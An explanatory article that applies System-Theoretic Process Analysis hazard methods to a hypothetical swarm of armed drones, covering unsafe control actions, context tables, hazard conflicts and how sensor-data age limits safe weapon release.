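# Unsafe Control Actions in Swarms of Autonomous Agents

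## Control loops, hazards and the example swarm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. An analyst using STPA treats safety as a control problem, listing the commands that people and programs in the system can give and working out when it would be dangerous to give or withhold each one. The method grew out of work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and its working manual is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). Most industrial users have applied it to safety, but the same steps can be used for security breaches or any other outcome that the people responsible for a system consider unacceptable.

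Older methods of hazard analysis look mainly for things that break. An engineer divides the system into parts, asks how each could fail, estimates how likely each failure is, and combines the results. According to Leveson and Thomas, this works only if the parts operate independently, each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole, there are no feedback loops between parts, and their interactions can be studied in pairs. Electromechanical machines came close enough to meeting these conditions. Systems that depend on software often do not, and swarms are even harder to analyze this way. A swarm is a group of agents that act on their own while someone, or the group itself, directs them as a group. What one drone in a swarm ought to do next can depend on what the others are doing, on a plan that software wrote, and on a person who has to watch all of them at once.

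### An accident in which the parts worked

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999 as it came down near the planet's south pole. No data came back from the descent, so the following account is a reconstruction.

The three landing legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. Each leg carried a sensor to detect contact with the ground. The flight software had to cut the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Engineers knew from tests that the jolt of unfolding made the sensors give a brief false signal. The software read each sensor a hundred times a second, treated two positive readings in a row as touchdown, and stored the result. It was not supposed to act on that result until the radar measured a height of 40 metres. By then the false signal had long since ended and the sensors passed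 a health check, but nothing had cleared the stored value. The software cut the engines while the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. The lander hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, instead of the 2.4 it was designed for.

The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) gives early shutdown as the "most probable cause". The Board, which the Jet Propulsion Laboratory set up after the loss, had no flight data to confirm this and considered six other explanations plausible. The conclusion rests mainly on ground tests. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of the lander's planned successor at Martian temperatures, and each time at least one leg gave a false signal long enough to count as touchdown.

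Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that no part failed and classes the loss as a "component interaction accident". She defines an engineering failure as a component's inability to do what its requirements specify. The noise from the legs was normal, and the software responded to it as its requirements specified. The JPL Special Review Board, however, wrote that the software "was not properly implemented".

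The project's documents partly reconcile them. The requirements for the whole lander forbade using the touchdown data until the craft was close to the ground. They did not mention the false signals that were the reason for the rule, and engineers left the rule out when they carried the requirements over into the software specification. The same requirements called for early sampling of the sensors to keep the load on the processor even. A separate inquiry by the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team found no software requirement to clear spurious signals. It also found that wrongly wired sensors had hidden those signals in the system test, which nobody repeated with the wiring corrected. The software therefore met its own specification but did not do what the system engineers intended.

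The label matters little for hazard analysis. Sturdier legs or a more reliable processor would not have saved the lander, because the command that doomed it would have been correct on the ground but was fatal at 40 metres. Leveson distinguishes reliability, the probability that something keeps meeting its requirements, from safety, the absence of accidents. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing toxins into the neighbourhood.

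### The vocabulary and the four steps

STPA has a small set of terms, and the lander supplies an instance of nearly all of them.

A **loss** is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or, here, the end of the mission. A **hazard** is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, such as a lander having no thrust while high above the ground. Designers distinguish the two because they control only some of the factors that turn a hazard into a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's example, a nuclear plant's engineers cannot control the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard.

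A **controller** is a person, program or organisation that gives commands to achieve a goal and receives feedback. On the lander, this was the flight software. A **control action** is a command from a controller to the thing it controls, here the order to cut the engines. **Feedback** is the information that comes back, here the readings from the legs and the radar. The **process model** is the controller's representation of the thing it controls and its surroundings. This is a mental model if the controller is a person, or stored values and the rules for updating them if it is a program. The lander's process model included a value for touchdown that was wrong during the last part of the descent, so the software gave the order to cut the engines, as it was designed to do for that value.

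The **control structure** is a diagram of who commands whom and what feedback returns. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up, so controllers with more authority sit higher. The diagram leaves out radios, cables and circuit boards. A command arrow means only that the design includes a path for that command. The command may still arrive late, never arrive or be refused. Drawing the diagram sometimes exposes a flaw immediately, such as a controller that can give a command but gets none of the feedback it needs to time the command correctly.

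An analysis has four steps:

1. Define its purpose: which losses to prevent, where the system ends and its environment begins, and which hazards lead to the losses.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. Go through the control actions and identify the unsafe ones.
4. Write loss scenarios, which are accounts of why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not take effect.

Analysts go back and forth between these steps. A dangerous command that leads to none of the listed hazards usually means the list is missing one.

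### Twelve drones, one supervisor

The running example is a swarm of twelve armed drones, invented for illustration. It follows the three-level structure in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021), which has one operator in charge of many aircraft. The weapons, most of the commands and the numbering of losses and hazards are not from that study. In early research cited there, one person could supervise roughly twelve aircraft, but only four or five if the person had to control them directly.

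| Controller | Commands | Recipient | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Approve Plan, Abort | Fleet controller | Proposed plans, state of the fleet |
| Fleet controller | Assign Task, Engage, Return | Individual drones | Position, health, sensor data, weapon status |
| On-board flight control | Steering, thrust, operation of sensors and weapon | The drone's own equipment | Readings from that equipment |

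The supervisor is a human. The fleet controller is software that draws up a plan, submits it for approval, and then turns the approved plan into commands for individual drones. The supervisor can't command drones directly and instead sends two commands to the fleet controller. Approve Plan lets a proposed plan go ahead, and Abort stops one that is under way. The fleet controller's commands to drones include Assign Task, which gives a drone a job such as watching a stretch of road. Engage orders a drone to attack a particular object with its weapon, and Return orders it back to base.

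A drone can influence the controllers above it without commanding them. Its report of an approaching vehicle may trigger an Engage command, but the report is still feedback. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about pilots, who have no authority over air traffic control but can declare an emergency, which obliges it to respond.

The stakeholders in the example want to prevent three losses:

- L-1: People come to harm who should not.
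- L-2: Drones are lost.
- L-3: The mission fails.

L-1 includes its last three words because the swarm carries weapons. If the loss were "people come to harm", every attack that went as intended on an enemy position would count as an accident, and analysts could not tell a good command from a bad one. From here on, an authorised target is an object that the approved plan permits the swarm to attack at the time of the attack.

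Four hazards lead to these losses. The brackets after each hazard list the losses it can cause. Leveson and Thomas recommend this notation so that readers can see the reason for every later result.

- H-1: The swarm releases a weapon at something other than an authorised target [L-1, L-3].
- H-2: Drones come closer to one another than the minimum separation [L-1, L-2, L-3].
- H-3: A drone acts outside its authorised area or time [L-1, L-2].
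- H-4: The swarm does not do a task on which people depend [L-1, L-3].

H-1 clearly traces to L-1. It also traces to L-3, because a weapon spent on the wrong object is no longer available for the right one. Two drones that break separation may collide, which could destroy them and perhaps end the mission, and in the worst case the wreckage lands on someone. A drone that strays beyond its area, or stays there after its permission has run out, may meet an airliner or a friendly air-defence battery that has not been notified of it. H-4 is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens, but if a convoy has set out relying on the swarm to watch the road ahead, the people in it are in danger when the swarm stops watching without alerting anyone.

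None of the four hazards names a cause. Listing "camera failure" or "supervisor distracted" at this stage would be a mistake, because each is only one way of reaching a hazard and draws attention away from the others. The hazards also do not contain the word "unsafe", which Leveson and Thomas warn against because a hazard such as "the drone flies unsafely" only restates the question. "Armed drones in flight" could lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard because the swarm has to be in that state to do its work.

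### One unsafe command, taken apart

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment, whether by being given, withheld, mistimed or wrongly sustained. The first one for the swarm reads:

**UCA-1: The fleet controller provides Engage when the object is not an authorised target [H-1].**

Leveson and Thomas build every such statement from five parts.

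| Part | In UCA-1 |
|---|---|
| Source: the controller that can give the command | The fleet controller |
| Type: the way in which the command is unsafe | Provides |
| Control action: the command itself | Engage |
| Context: the state of affairs that makes it unsafe | When the object is not an authorised target |
| Link to hazards | H-1 |

The context determines whether a command such as Engage is unsafe. Designers would never have included a command that was dangerous in every context. One common error is to state the result instead of the context, as in "the fleet controller provides Engage and kills a bystander", which gives a designer no condition to guard against.

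The other error is to write the controller's belief into the context instead of the facts, as in "the fleet controller provides Engage when it wrongly takes the object for a target". A wrong belief is one of several causes of UCA-1. The supervisor may also have approved a plan that listed the wrong object, or the fleet controller may have correct information but apply a faulty rule to it. An analyst who writes one cause into the context excludes the others before the fourth step, where causes are meant to be identified.

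The command in UCA-1 may not cause harm, since the drone may be out of range or the supervisor may press Abort in time. Leveson and Thomas would still keep the entry, because STPA is a worst-case method and because nobody would deliberately design a fleet controller to give such a command and rely on a later safeguard to prevent harm. The drawback is that the analysis gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell from UCA-1 alone whether the command would occur once in ten missions or once in ten thousand.

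Leveson and Thomas derive safety constraints for the whole system by inverting its hazards. If the hazard is that aircraft violate minimum separation, the constraint is that they must maintain it. Inverting an unsafe control action in the same way gives a controller constraint, which states what a particular controller must or must not do.

**C-1: The fleet controller must not provide Engage when the object is not an authorised target.**

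If the unsafe action consists in withholding a command, the inversion runs the other way and the rule begins with "must provide".

C-1 places requirements on the design, even though it seems obvious. To comply, the fleet controller needs a process model that covers what the object is, where it is, and whether the approved plan still permits an attack on it. Each item needs feedback to stay correct, so a designer can ask which sensor or message supplies that feedback and how old the information may be. The lander's engineers had a similar rule for the whole craft but failed to carry it through to the program that had to implement it.

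C-1 is also incomplete, since a fleet controller that never gave Engage would satisfy it. If the swarm is there to protect the convoy, that fleet controller would cause H-4. Leveson describes the same conflict in automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency. The designer has to decide which rule takes priority and when, and needs both rules in writing to do so.

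## The four ways a command can be unsafe

UCA-1 covers only one fault, attacking the wrong object. To find the others, including failing to attack when the convoy needs it, an analyst checks every command in the control structure against four guide words. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the guide words with an airliner's automatic brakes.

| Guide word | What makes the command unsafe | Example |
|---|---|---|
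| Not provided | The controller does not give the command, and a hazard follows | The system does not brake after landing |
| Provided | The controller gives the command, and a hazard follows | The system brakes during a normal takeoff |
| Too early, too late, out of order | The controller gives a command that could have been safe, but at the wrong time or in the wrong place in a sequence | The system starts to brake too many seconds after touchdown |
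| Stopped too soon, applied too long | The controller gives a continuous command but keeps it up for the wrong duration | The system stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

An unsafe command is a timing fault only if it could have been safe at another time. Braking is the right command after a landing, so braking too late is a timing fault. Braking is never right during a normal takeoff, so braking then belongs under "provided". One command can have several entries under the same guide word, or none.

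Guide words are older than STPA. Imperial Chemical Industries developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) in 1964, according to Thomas's MIT doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). A HAZOP team takes a quantity, such as the flow in a pipe, and works through words like "none", "more of" and "reverse" to find departures from what the designers intended. SHARD, a later method for software, applies "omission", "commission", "early" and "late" to data flows. STPA uses similar words, but unlike a HAZOP team, an STPA analyst also records a command that the designers intended if it leads to a hazard.

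### How the list reached its present wording

Leveson's working paper *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (2004) gave an early version of the list, with four types of inadequate control. A controller could fail to give a required command, give an incorrect or unsafe one, give a correct one too late, or stop a correct one too soon. Leveson applied the list to TCAS II, the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. TCAS might give no instruction when aircraft are on a near-collision course, give one that reduces the vertical distance between them, give one too late for the pilot to respond, or withdraw one before the danger has passed. The list omitted commands that last too long. It included late commands, with "at the wrong time" in brackets, but had no separate entries for commands given too early or out of order.

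By 2013, the list in Thomas's thesis included "too early", "out of sequence" and "applied too long". Thomas dates "applied too long" to 2011, when a more systematic procedure revealed hazardous commands that earlier analyses had missed. His first type also covered required commands that are given but not followed, such as a TCAS instruction that a pilot ignores.

Leveson and Thomas removed that clause in 2018. If a command is sent but has no effect, the analyst now deals with it in the fourth step, when identifying loss scenarios, so the guide words cover only what the controller does. They also explicitly limited duration faults to continuous commands. Later authors have mostly kept this scheme. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses the same four types to analyse how people might lose control of AI systems. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run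 Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) shortens the names to "provided", "not provided", "duration" and "timing", and applies them to feedback as well as commands.

### Wrong amount, wrong direction, wrong duration

"Provided" has three subtypes. In some contexts the command is unsafe whatever its content, as with braking during a normal takeoff. In others the controller gives the right command in the wrong amount, such as braking too weakly after landing. The controller may also get the direction wrong, such as by braking harder on one side so that the aircraft veers off its line. Amount and direction matter only for commands with parameters, which are values the controller sets when it gives the command.

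The swarm's commands could have parameters too. If Engage specifies how many weapons to release, releasing two may harm bystanders when releasing one would not. If Return specifies a route, that route may send a drone into its neighbours.

The duration guide word applies only to commands that last. Leveson and Thomas compare two designs for the same aircraft brakes. In the first, the aircraft brakes for as long as the system keeps sending Brake. If the system starts on time but stops too soon, an analyst needs the duration guide word to record the fault. In the second, the system sends Start Brake and later Stop Brake. Neither command has a meaningful duration, so the analyst records the same fault under the timing guide word, as Stop Brake given too early.

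Engage is a discrete command, since the fleet controller can't keep up an attack order after the weapon has gone. Assign Task is continuous in this swarm. A drone watches its stretch of road for as long as the fleet controller keeps the assignment in place, which gives the catalogue its second entry:

**UCA-2: The fleet controller stops providing Assign Task before the convoy has passed the stretch of road under watch [H-4].**

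If the designers replaced this command with separate commands to start and stop watching, the entry would become "provides Stop Watching before the convoy has passed".

### Thomas's two types

Thomas gives unsafe control actions a formal structure and reduces the four types to two. He writes each unsafe action as a four-tuple, an ordered set of four items:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

The first four parts of the UCA-1 statement are the source controller, type, control action and context. The type, T, is either "provided" or "not provided".

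UCA-1 becomes (fleet controller, provided, Engage, object is not an authorised target). The tuple as a whole counts as hazardous only if it can cause at least one hazard on the list. The context, Co, is one or more conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as "train motion: stopped". No two conditions may use the same variable. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) still builds entries from these four parts, as in a computer that shifts a car into Park while the car is moving.

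With only two types, timing has to go into the context. In one example from the 2013 thesis, a space station's robotic arm captures an arriving vehicle "too early". An engineer can do little with a rule against this, because it doesn't specify how early is too early. Thomas rewrites the entry so that the arm captures the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on. The type is now "provided", and the engineer has a condition to detect and guard against. Similarly, he changes a pilot starting an overtaking manoeuvre "too late" to the pilot starting it after the clearance has expired.

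### What four prompts add to two types

Defining timing formally makes it easier to see how much the two types can cover. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (Petzold and von Hanxleden, 2024) expresses the rule against each kind of unsafe action in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a sequence of moments. In the table below, c means that the context holds and a means that the controller is sending the command. G means "at every moment", X means "at the next moment", and ¬ means "not". In the row for "provided", c is the context that makes the command unsafe. In the other rows, it is the context in which the command is due.

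| Type | Formula | The controller's duty in words |
|---|---|---|
| Provided | G(c → ¬a) | Never send the command while c holds |
| Too late | (c → a) ∧ G(¬c → X(c → a)) | Send it at the first moment when c holds |
| Too early | G((¬c ∧ Xc) → ¬a) | Do not send it at the moment just before c begins |
| Applied too long | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬c → ¬a)) | Having sent it during c, stop when c ends |
| Stopped too soon | G((c ∧ a) → X(¬a → ¬c)) | Having sent it during c, do not stop while c lasts |

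"Not provided" is missing from the table because it has two readings. It can require the controller to send the command at every moment while the context holds, G(c → a), or at least once before the context ends. Petzold and von Hanxleden point out that the first reading also forbids sending the command late or stopping it early, so three types overlap. They adopt the second reading to keep the types separate. In the swarm, one Return order is enough to bring a drone home, but a drone watching a road needs its assignment the whole time.

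Every rule in the table restricts either sending or not sending, so Thomas's two types are enough in principle. But the timing and duration rules involve more than one moment, so to express them as contexts, an analyst has to include some history, such as "more than ten seconds after the emergency began". Leveson and Thomas allow this and include previous actions in what a context may contain.

The formulas are also narrower than the ordinary meaning of the words. The formula for "too early" covers only the last moment before the context begins, so a controller that sent a single command two moments early would satisfy it. This is a serious gap for an irreversible command like Engage.

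If two types are enough in principle, the other prompts are useful only if they help analysts find more unsafe commands. "Applied too long" is the best evidence that they do. A command that lasts too long is provided in a context that has become unsafe, so Leveson's early list already covered it in principle, but analysts missed such cases until 2011. Thomas also says that keeping "too early" and "too late" separate often helps analysts identify more causes of accidents. He bases this on experience and gives no counts.

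The extra prompts produce some duplicates. In Thomas's analysis of automatic train doors, the same fault appears under two headings, as opening the doors before the train has stopped and as opening them while it is moving. A duplicate only adds a line to the analysis, so it is a smaller problem than a missed command may be. It is therefore sensible to search with all four guide words and then replace any vague "too early" with the condition that makes the command too early.

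### A context table for Engage

The two types also allow a more systematic search. In Thomas's procedure, the analyst derives variables from the hazards, lists the values each can take, and forms every combination of values. The analyst then judges whether giving the command would be hazardous in each combination, and does the same for withholding it.

Four yes/no variables decide whether the fleet controller can safely give Engage:

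- **Listed target:** the approved plan names the object as a target.
- **Accurate position:** the error in the object's position is within the weapon's effect, so that a weapon aimed at the estimated position would still hit it.
- **Protected people nearby:** people who should not come to harm are within the weapon's reach.
- **Authorisation in force:** the permission to attack has neither expired nor been withdrawn.

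An authorised target, as defined earlier, is an object that is both listed and permitted. The table separates these conditions because an object can stay on the list after the permission has run out. Four yes/no variables give 16 contexts. Thomas shortens such tables by writing "doesn't matter" where a variable can't change the answer, and this table uses a dash instead.

| Listed target | Accurate position | Protected people nearby | Authorisation in force | Is giving Engage unsafe? | Contexts covered |
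|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | – | Yes | 8 |
| Yes | No | – | – | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 |

Giving the command is unsafe in 15 of the 16 contexts. The share of attacks that go wrong should be lower than 15 in 16, because the contexts are not equally likely and a working fleet controller should order most of its attacks in the one safe context, shown in the last row.

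The row with protected people nearby exposes a flaw in the list of hazards. H-1 covered only a weapon released at something other than an authorised target. Here the target is authorised and the weapon hits it, yet a bystander dies. H-1 therefore becomes:

- H-1: The swarm releases a weapon at something other than an authorised target, or within reach of protected people [L-1, L-3].

The catalogue gains two entries:

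**UCA-3: The fleet controller provides Engage when the error in the object's position exceeds the weapon's effect [H-1].**

**UCA-4: The fleet controller provides Engage when protected people are within the weapon's reach [H-1].**

The table also adds to the C-1 requirements for the fleet controller's process model. Thomas requires a process model to contain at least the variables and values of the hazardous contexts, so the fleet controller must also track the error in the object's position and protected people nearby.

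### When giving and withholding are both unsafe

So far the table covers only cases where Engage is given, and none of the four variables makes an attack necessary. A fifth variable corrects this by recording whether the people the swarm protects, here the convoy, are under attack.

There are now 32 contexts, and giving Engage is unsafe in 30 of them. Withholding it is unsafe in the four contexts where the convoy is under attack, the object is a listed target, and its position is known accurately enough for a hit. The example assumes that only listed targets attack the convoy, so striking anything else would not help defend it.

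**UCA-5: The fleet controller does not provide Engage when a listed target is attacking the convoy and the error in its position is within the weapon's effect [H-4].**

These are the four contexts:

| Protected people nearby | Authorisation in force | Giving Engage | Withholding Engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe [H-4] |
| Yes | Yes | Unsafe [H-1] | Unsafe [H-4] |
| No | No | Unsafe [H-1, H-3] | Unsafe [H-4] |
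| Yes | No | Unsafe [H-1, H-3] | Unsafe [H-4] |

In three of them the fleet controller has no safe choice. Thomas defines this situation with three functions. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if hazard H results when controller SC provides command CA in context Co. HNP is true if the hazard results when SC does not provide it. R(SC, CA, Co) is true if the design requires SC to give the command in that context. A safe design has to satisfy two conditions for every hazard, controller, command and context:

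HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, even for different hazards, R would have to be both false and true. No program can meet such a specification. The analyst can find these conflicts before anyone has designed the controller, just by searching for contexts that appear on both the HP and HNP lists.

Thomas describes the same conflict for train doors when a fire breaks out while the train is moving. He looks for solutions outside the door controller. The designers could give passengers a way into the next carriage and have the braking system stop the train so that the dangerous context ends sooner.

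The swarm's designers can use the same two approaches. To stop permission from running out during an attack, they could have the plan authorise the defence of the convoy until it arrives. This removes the context in which lapsed permission is the only obstacle. In the context where protected people are also nearby, their presence becomes the only obstacle. For that case, the designers could arm some drones with a weapon with a smaller effect, so that fewer people are within its reach, or give the swarm a way to warn the convoy and turn it back. Each change adds commands or permissions that need the same analysis. For example, a permission that lasts until the convoy arrives is dangerous if nobody cancels it when the convoy changes its route.

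Redesign will not remove every conflict. Thomas allows designers to rank the hazards and accept the lesser one, but he warns that it is generally unacceptable to build a system that causes a hazard on purpose. Ranking is especially hard here because H-1 and H-4 lead to the same losses. The stakeholders should decide before the mission whether the risk to bystanders outweighs the risk to the convoy. Leaving that decision to the supervisor during the attack would not remove the conflict, because the supervisor would have to choose between the same two unsafe commands. Petzold and von Hanxleden also require analysts to resolve such conflicts before they derive a model of the controller's behaviour from the rules.

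The count of three depends on the assumption that only listed vehicles attack the convoy. If an unlisted vehicle could also attack, withholding Engage would be unsafe in eight contexts, and seven of them would be conflicts.

### Are the four categories complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete" and say that no other category of unsafe control action exists. They give no proof alongside the claim, but Thomas's two types provide most of a proof.

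At any moment a controller either gives a particular command or does not, so any unsafe action involving that command is either giving it or withholding it. The timing and duration categories divide these two cases more finely. An uninterrupted command has one start and one end. It can start too early or too late, and it can stop too soon or last too long. Order is timing relative to another command or event.

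Commands that stop and restart, or that are repeated, are harder to classify. Suppose the assignment to watch a road starts and ends on time but drops out for a few seconds every minute. The convoy may drive into an ambush during one of the gaps, and an analyst can record each gap as "not provided". If the fleet controller gives Engage twice when one attack was enough, the second command is "provided when the drone has already attacked the target". Both faults fit the categories only because the context can include recent commands.

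A command's parameters can also be wrong in ways that amount and direction don't cover. For example, an Engage command can name the wrong object. UCA-1 handles this by including the object's identity in the context. In a swarm, the UCA must also specify which drone the command is for, since "the fleet controller provides Return" could refer to any of twelve drones. Thomas notes that the formal structure may need an additional destination field when one controller can send the same command to several recipients.

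The proof also depends on what counts as a control action. If a drone receives Return and flies on, a hazard arises even though the fleet controller gave the right command at the right time. In the 2018 version, that case belongs to the loss scenarios. The categories are therefore complete only for what controllers command, not for every way a hazard can arise.

Within those limits the claim is correct but a weak guarantee. The same proof would have worked for Leveson's 2004 list, because it already included both giving a command and withholding one, yet analysts using that list still missed commands that lasted too long. An analyst can know that every unsafe command belongs under some heading and still not know which contexts to examine.

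It is harder to make the list of contexts complete. Thomas's procedure generates every combination of the variables and values the analyst lists, but Thomas acknowledges that it still relies on the analyst to find the relevant variables. The table of 16 contexts for Engage was completely filled in, yet it contained no conflicts because it left out whether the convoy was under attack. The choice of values can also hide differences. "Protected people nearby" has the same value for one bystander as for fifty, although the stakeholders might rank the hazards differently in the two cases. Adding variables makes the search longer, and ten yes/no variables already give 1,024 contexts. Analysts keep the number down by grouping conditions, as Thomas does when he treats fire, smoke and toxic gas as a single "emergency" that requires people to leave the train.

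The list of commands can also have gaps. Leveson and Thomas point out that mislabeling a command as feedback does little harm, because analysts examine missing and delayed feedback in the next step and reach the same scenario. But analysts don't apply the guide words to a command that is missing from the control structure. The supervisor in the example can abort a whole plan but has no command to stop a single drone, so an analyst who works only through the existing commands will never write "the supervisor does not provide Stop Drone".

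The catalogue can also miss unsafe combinations of commands, because each entry concerns one command from one controller. For example, the fleet controller may order two drones to return by routes that are each safe alone but cross at the same height. An analyst can record this by including one Return command in the context of the other, but has to think of the pair first, and twelve drones form 66 pairs.

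## Commands given when they should be withheld: engaging on old sensor data

An analyst who applies the guide word "provided" to Engage will soon think of old sensor data, and may write "the fleet controller engages on stale data". Stale data is sensor data old enough that the world may have changed in a way that matters to the command. The entry looks sensible, but it breaks the rule of Leveson and Thomas against describing the controller's information in place of the facts. This version follows the rule:

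**The fleet controller provides Engage when the object has left the aim area [H-1].**

The aim area is the circle around the aim point within which the weapon would still hit the object. Old sensor data is one reason the fleet controller might give the engage command after the object has left this area.

### The state of the world and the state of the data

The difference between the two entries shows up when the age of the data and the position of the object vary separately.

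| | Object still in the aim area | Object has left the aim area |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh data** | The weapon hits | The weapon misses, for example because a faulty sensor gave the wrong position |
| **Stale data** | The weapon hits, for example because the truck was parked | The weapon misses |

The outcome depends on the column. "Engages on stale data" covers the bottom row, so it includes a harmless case and omits a harmful one.

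Leveson and Thomas describe a case in which Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would switch to a different missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. The unsafe control action was "the pilot provides Fire when the software will release a live missile". Fresher sensor data would not have helped, because the pilot did not know how the software worked.

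The original entry has a good defense. A program has only its own record of an object's position, so it cannot directly check a rule against engaging objects that have left the aim area. It can check the age of a track, the controller's record of one object's position and movement, by subtracting the time of the last observation from the time on its clock. That age is an actual state of the controller, like the number of weapons left, so an analyst can state it without guessing what the controller believes.

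The definition of an unsafe control action also supports the reply, because it assumes a worst-case environment. When the track is older than the limit, the worst case is that the object is driving away at full speed, and engaging then leads to the hazard. The entry needs to state the limit in seconds because "stale" is too vague.

The catalogue should keep the entry about the object, because an entry about age would miss the faulty sensor. The age limit belongs under that entry, as a constraint that software can enforce. Thomas's hierarchy of process-model variables, in which an analyst traces a high-level condition down to more detailed ones, can connect the two. Here "object in the aim area" would be at the top, with the last observed position, the time of that observation and the object's possible speed below it.

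The entry about the object doesn't yet cover a truck that is inside the aim area when the fleet controller gives Engage but leaves before the weapon arrives. The context therefore becomes "when the object is outside the aim area or could leave it before the weapon arrives".

### How old is too old

An object that moves at speed v for a time T can travel at most vT. If the weapon still works at a distance r from the aim point, the object cannot escape as long as

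vT < r, or T < r/v

T is the total delay between the observation and the weapon's arrival. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and the fleet controller aims at its last observed position.

| Stage | Delay | Distance the vehicle can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the observation when the drone sends it | 2 s | 30 m |
| Radio link | 1 s | 15 m |
| Decision | 5 s | 75 m |
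| Weapon flight | 10 s | 150 m |
| **Total** | **18 s** | **270 m** |

People usually mean the first two stages when they talk about old data, but those stages account for only 45 of the 270 metres. Halving them would reduce the total by less than cutting two seconds from the decision would.

The fleet controller has to decide before the weapon flies, so it needs a limit on age at the moment of release. If A is the age of the observation at that moment and F is the flight time, then T = A + F, and the rule becomes:

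**The fleet controller must not provide Engage unless A < r/v − F.**

With an effect radius of 30 metres, r/v is 2 seconds. Subtracting the 10-second flight leaves minus 8 seconds, so no observation could be fresh enough. This weapon cannot safely attack this vehicle, however good the sensors are. A weapon that tolerated the full 18 seconds would need an effect radius of more than 270 metres, which would endanger everyone in an area more than 81 times as large.

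Designers can avoid this by correcting the weapon's course in flight. T then starts at the last observation used for a correction. If that observation comes one second before impact, the vehicle can move 15 metres, which is within the radius. A sensor error of up to 10 metres leaves only 20 metres for movement, so T must stay below 1.33 seconds.

Predicting the vehicle's future position improves the average shot on an open road, but a worst-case limit has to allow for a driver who brakes or turns. Suppose the fleet controller aims 270 metres ahead and the driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared just after the observation. The vehicle stops after 37.5 metres, and the weapon lands 232.5 metres beyond it. The worst-case limit must also set v to the speed the vehicle could reach, because a parked truck can drive off.

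Bystanders can move as well. During a 10-second flight, a car travelling at 15 metres per second could enter the weapon's reach from 150 metres away. UCA-4 covers only protected people already within reach, so it needs the same extension as the entry about the object.

### Why more frequent reports can make the picture older

Whether having every drone report more often gives fresher tracks depends on the link. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser (2012), in *Real-Time Status: How Often Should One Update?*, measured freshness by the age of information, the time since the newest received report was generated. The age grows by one second per second until a newer report arrives, then drops to the time that report took to arrive.

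Their simplest model has one source and one link. Reports arise at random moments at an average rate λ, wait in line, and go out in the order they were made. The link takes a random time over each, with an average of 1/μ. The load ρ = λ/μ is the share of the link's capacity in use, and the average age is

Δ = (1/μ) × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ))

The first term in the bracket is the time to send a report. The second is large when reports are rare, and the third grows without limit as the link approaches full load. Average age is lowest at a load of about 53 per cent. If the link takes 0.1 seconds to send each report, a single drone's average age is 0.61 seconds at 2 reports a second, 0.35 seconds at 5.3, and 1.02 seconds at 9.

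Yates and Kaul, in *Real-Time Status Updating*, extended the model to several sources that share one queue. They found that each source has an optimal rate, given how much traffic the others send. For twelve drones on the same link, each drone's average age is close to its average interval between reports plus the average time a report spends in the link, which is 1/(μ − λ) with λ now the total from all drones. The sum overstates the exact average by less than 0.1 seconds in these cases:

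| One drone reports every | Load on the link | Time in the link | Average age, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 60% | 0.25 s | 2.25 s |
| 1.5 s | 80% | 0.5 s | 2.0 s |
| 1.25 s | 96% | 2.5 s | 3.75 s |

Shortening each drone's reporting interval from 2 seconds to 1.5 slightly reduces the age of the data. Shortening it further to 1.25 seconds nearly doubles the age, and the vehicle from the earlier example travels another 26 metres in the extra 1.75 seconds. If each drone reports more often than every 1.2 seconds, the link can't keep up and the age keeps growing.

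A drone can also make its own data fresher by overusing the link, but this makes the other drones' data older. If eleven drones report every 1.5 seconds and the twelfth switches to every 0.6 seconds, the average age of the twelfth drone's data falls from 2.0 to about 1.6 seconds, while the average for the other eleven rises to about 2.5 seconds. Letting each drone tune its own reporting rate may therefore leave the swarm as a whole with older data.

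These figures depend on random traffic and a strict queue. Reports would wait less if drones transmitted in fixed turns, and a drone could overwrite an unsent report with a newer one to keep old reports from piling up. *Age of Information*, by Yates, Sun and colleagues, reviews work on such designs for systems in which sources send time-stamped updates with limited resources. Average age is the wrong quantity for a safety rule, since a link with an average age of 2 seconds will sometimes deliver a much older track. The fleet controller has to check the time stamp of each track before using it.

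### The Gettysburg shootdown

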